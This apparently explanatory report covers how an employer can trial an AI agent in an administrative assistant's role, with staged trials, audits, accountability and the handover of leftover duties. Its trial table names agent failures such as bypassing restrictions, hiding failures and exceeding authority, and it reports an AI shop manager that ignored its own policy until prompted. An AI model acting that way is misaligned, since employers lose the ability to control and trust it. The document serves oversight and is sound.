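A trial will measure the minutes well but the error rates badly. Showing with 95 percent confidence that an error rate is below 4 in 1,000 takes about 750 audited meetings without an error, or nine months of this assistant's work. Distinguishing an error rate of 4 in 1,000 from one of 2 in 1,000 would take roughly 12,000 meetings with each method. For rare errors, an employer has to rely more on how much harm an error would cause and whether anyone could undo it.

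The minutes spent should also be measured with a clock rather than estimated. Lijo notes that experienced developers in a METR study were off by about 40 percentage points when they estimated how much AI had sped them up.

### Four stages of a trial

*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) recommends relaxing approval requirements only as an agent demonstrates reliability, much as Team Agent's users wanted. *CAGE-1* (2026), a framework for evaluating companies' agents, advises most of them to begin with agents that only retrieve information or prepare actions for approval. A trial for an assistant's role could go through four stages:

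| Stage | What to measure | Grounds for moving on | Grounds for stopping |
|---|---|---|---|
| Working in parallel, unseen | Tasks missed, false alarms, and things the assistant did that the agent didn't | The agent finds nearly all its work, and someone has agreed to do the rest | It would have leaked something or exceeded its authority |
| Drafting for approval | Minutes spent reviewing and correcting, and planted errors caught | Total time falls and reviewers still catch the planted errors | Reviewing takes as long as doing the work, or reviewers approve what they haven't read |
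| Acting within limits | Actions people had to undo, attempts to get round a limit, and colleagues' time | Enough clean audits for the cost of an error in that kind of work | It bypasses a restriction or hides a failure |
| Wider authority | Random audits, staged rare events, and duties colleagues have stopped doing | None: the owner renews the authority at fixed dates | A serious error went unnoticed, or nobody can take over any more |

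In a parallel trial, the agent works on a copy of the inbox and can't send anything. The staff should still know about the trial, because some of Team Agent's users felt watched even though everyone had signed a consent form. The comparison with the assistant's work gets less reliable as a task goes on, because if the agent would have asked the caterer something that the assistant didn't, nobody knows what the caterer would have replied.

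When the agent drafts work for people to approve, the trial tests the reviewers as well as the agent. If they approve 99 percent of the drafts, the drafts may be excellent or the reviewers may be reading carelessly. Planting a few known errors shows which it is, and someone removes those errors before anything goes out. Very close supervision can defeat the purpose of using an agent, though. A practitioner in *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) said it turns a user into "more of a maintainer of AI".

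Limits on the agent's actions should depend on what people can undo, so it might book a room without approval but not cancel an outside event. The limits can also differ by type of work. *Autonomous intelligence for mining productivity* (2026) describes a mining control system that lets operators choose between suggestion, approval and automatic action for each kind of situation. Similarly, an assistant's agent could handle rooms by itself but only draft emails to the board, not send them.

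An agent with wider authority has duties that nobody prompts it to do. *The AI Manager Wrote the Rule* (Goryachev, 2026) reports that an AI manager at a shop run by Andon Labs wrote an attendance policy, then let an employee arrive late for 17 of 23 shifts and acted only when a person asked it to look. An employer can test whether an agent notices problems unprompted by staging one, such as a supplier who quietly stops delivering. If the underlying model changes, the agent should return to drafting, because Pan and colleagues found that newer models can break agents that had been working.

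The employer should write down the grounds for stopping the trial before it begins, when nobody has yet spent months trying to make it succeed. Chatrath and colleagues add the useful precaution of choosing the rules for human review using one set of cases and then testing them, unchanged, on new ones.

### Who answers for the agent's work

An agent can't pay damages or lose a licence, so legal responsibility falls on the people and companies that use it. In 2024, a Canadian small-claims tribunal ordered Air Canada to compensate a passenger whom its website chatbot had misinformed about bereavement fares. The tribunal rejected the suggestion that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions. The ruling doesn't bind other courts, but it follows the ordinary idea that a company is responsible for what it tells customers. Whether the company can recover the money from the agent's developer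 depends largely on their contract.

Professionals keep their duties when they delegate work to an agent. The American Bar Association advised US lawyers in 2024 that their duties of competence, confidentiality and supervision still apply when they use generative AI. A pharmacist who lets an agent screen prescriptions would presumably also keep the "corresponding responsibility" for controlled drugs.

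These rules determine who is accountable after something goes wrong, but that person may have had no real chance to prevent it. Strauss observed that delegated work brings both discretion and accountability, and that someone still has to supervise it and correct mistakes. An agent's owner therefore needs access to its logs, enough time to read them, and the power to stop it. A simple test is to ask the owner, without warning, to stop the agent, and see how long it takes.

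### Calling an agent an employee

Some companies now give agents job titles and list them on the organisation chart. For *Putting AI on the Org Chart* (2026), Wiles, Hsu and colleagues surveyed 1,261 managers in human resources and finance, and 23 percent said their organisation does this. The researchers then gave managers five documents with planted errors and told them that an AI tool, an AI employee or a human employee had written them.

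Across all the managers, the label "AI employee" made no statistically significant difference compared with "AI tool". Among those whose organisations already list agents on a chart, it reduced the share of errors caught by 7 percentage points, or about 16 percent, and raised requests for someone else to review the work by 22 points. These managers also assigned less of the responsibility to themselves and more to the AI.

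The result calls for some caution because it comes from a preliminary draft and a subgroup of at most roughly 290 managers, divided between three labels. Companies that put agents on their charts also differ from others in ways the experiment couldn't control for, such as being larger and more enthusiastic about AI. But the label is easy to change, so even moderate evidence is a good reason to choose it carefully.

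Putting an agent on the chart can help colleagues see what it does and where to send complaints, and some of Team Agent's users trusted it more because it had a personality. In Human Resources Director's *The hidden cost of calling your AI agent an employee* (2026), Wiles advises that a person should own every agent and answer for its mistakes. An entry such as "Room bookings: office manager, using an agent" would give colleagues the same information and make clear who is responsible.

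### Fitting the agent to the job or the job to the agent

The companies that Pan and colleagues studied mostly fitted agents into existing processes. People who know the process can then spot the agent's mistakes and take over when it fails. But the agent also has to cope with conventions that suit people. For example, it may have to guess from a file's name whether the file is the final version.

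Others want to reorganise the work itself. *The AI-Native Large-Scale Agile Software Development Manifesto* (2026) proposes software teams in which a supervising agent assigns work to specialised agents for requirements, testing and review. Deloitte's *The work chart vs. org chart* argues that companies can merge roles and remove layers of management because AI reduces the coordination that required them. Deloitte sells advice on such reorganisations, and Team Agent gave many of its users more to coordinate, which counts against the premise. AI may well reduce routine status reporting while exceptions still need people.

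Small changes that make conventions explicit seem worthwhile under either approach. An office can label final documents and choose one place for requests. Qadri and colleagues also recommend separate permissions for agents and an easy way to undo everything an agent did.

Abolishing the job is a much bigger step, and an employer should wait until the trial has covered the year's rare events. In *The Delegation Divide* (2026), two AI models rated 18,796 task statements. By their ratings, agents could do a substantial part of 47.6 percent of the tasks but take over only 2.4 percent completely. These ratings are not test results, but if they are even roughly right, small pieces of human work will remain throughout the day. If the assistant has left, the company will have to find someone else to do them.

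### Handing over what is left

By the end of the trial, the employer should have a list of duties that the simulation left out and the agent doesn't perform reliably. Each one needs a holder, who may be a person or the agent with some extra support. For an administrative assistant's job, part of the list might look like this:

| Duty | Holder | What the holder needs |
|---|---|---|
| Noticing that the director's passport will expire before a trip | Agent | The expiry date and a monthly check |
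| Passing on a supplier's remark about rising prices | Agent | Someone in purchasing who wants such messages |
| Teaching newcomers to use the expenses system | A named person in finance | Enough claims to process by hand to stay in practice |
| Settling an argument over a room | Office manager | Authority over both departments |
| Acting on signs that the director is breaking the law | Compliance officer | A way for the agent to report that the director can't block |

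The third column matters because the old assistant got what it lists by doing the job. An office manager who never sees the bookings won't know that two departments have been quarrelling for a month. Telling the manager to "keep an eye on it" provides neither the information nor the time to do so.

An employer can also decide to drop a duty, such as remembering birthdays, and tell the people who benefited from it.

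If an agent takes over three-fifths of the assistant's work, the remaining hours add up to two days a week, but the work can arise on any day. A company that keeps the assistant only on Mondays and Tuesdays therefore needs someone else ready when, for example, a visitor turns up on Thursday for a meeting that the agent moved to Friday.
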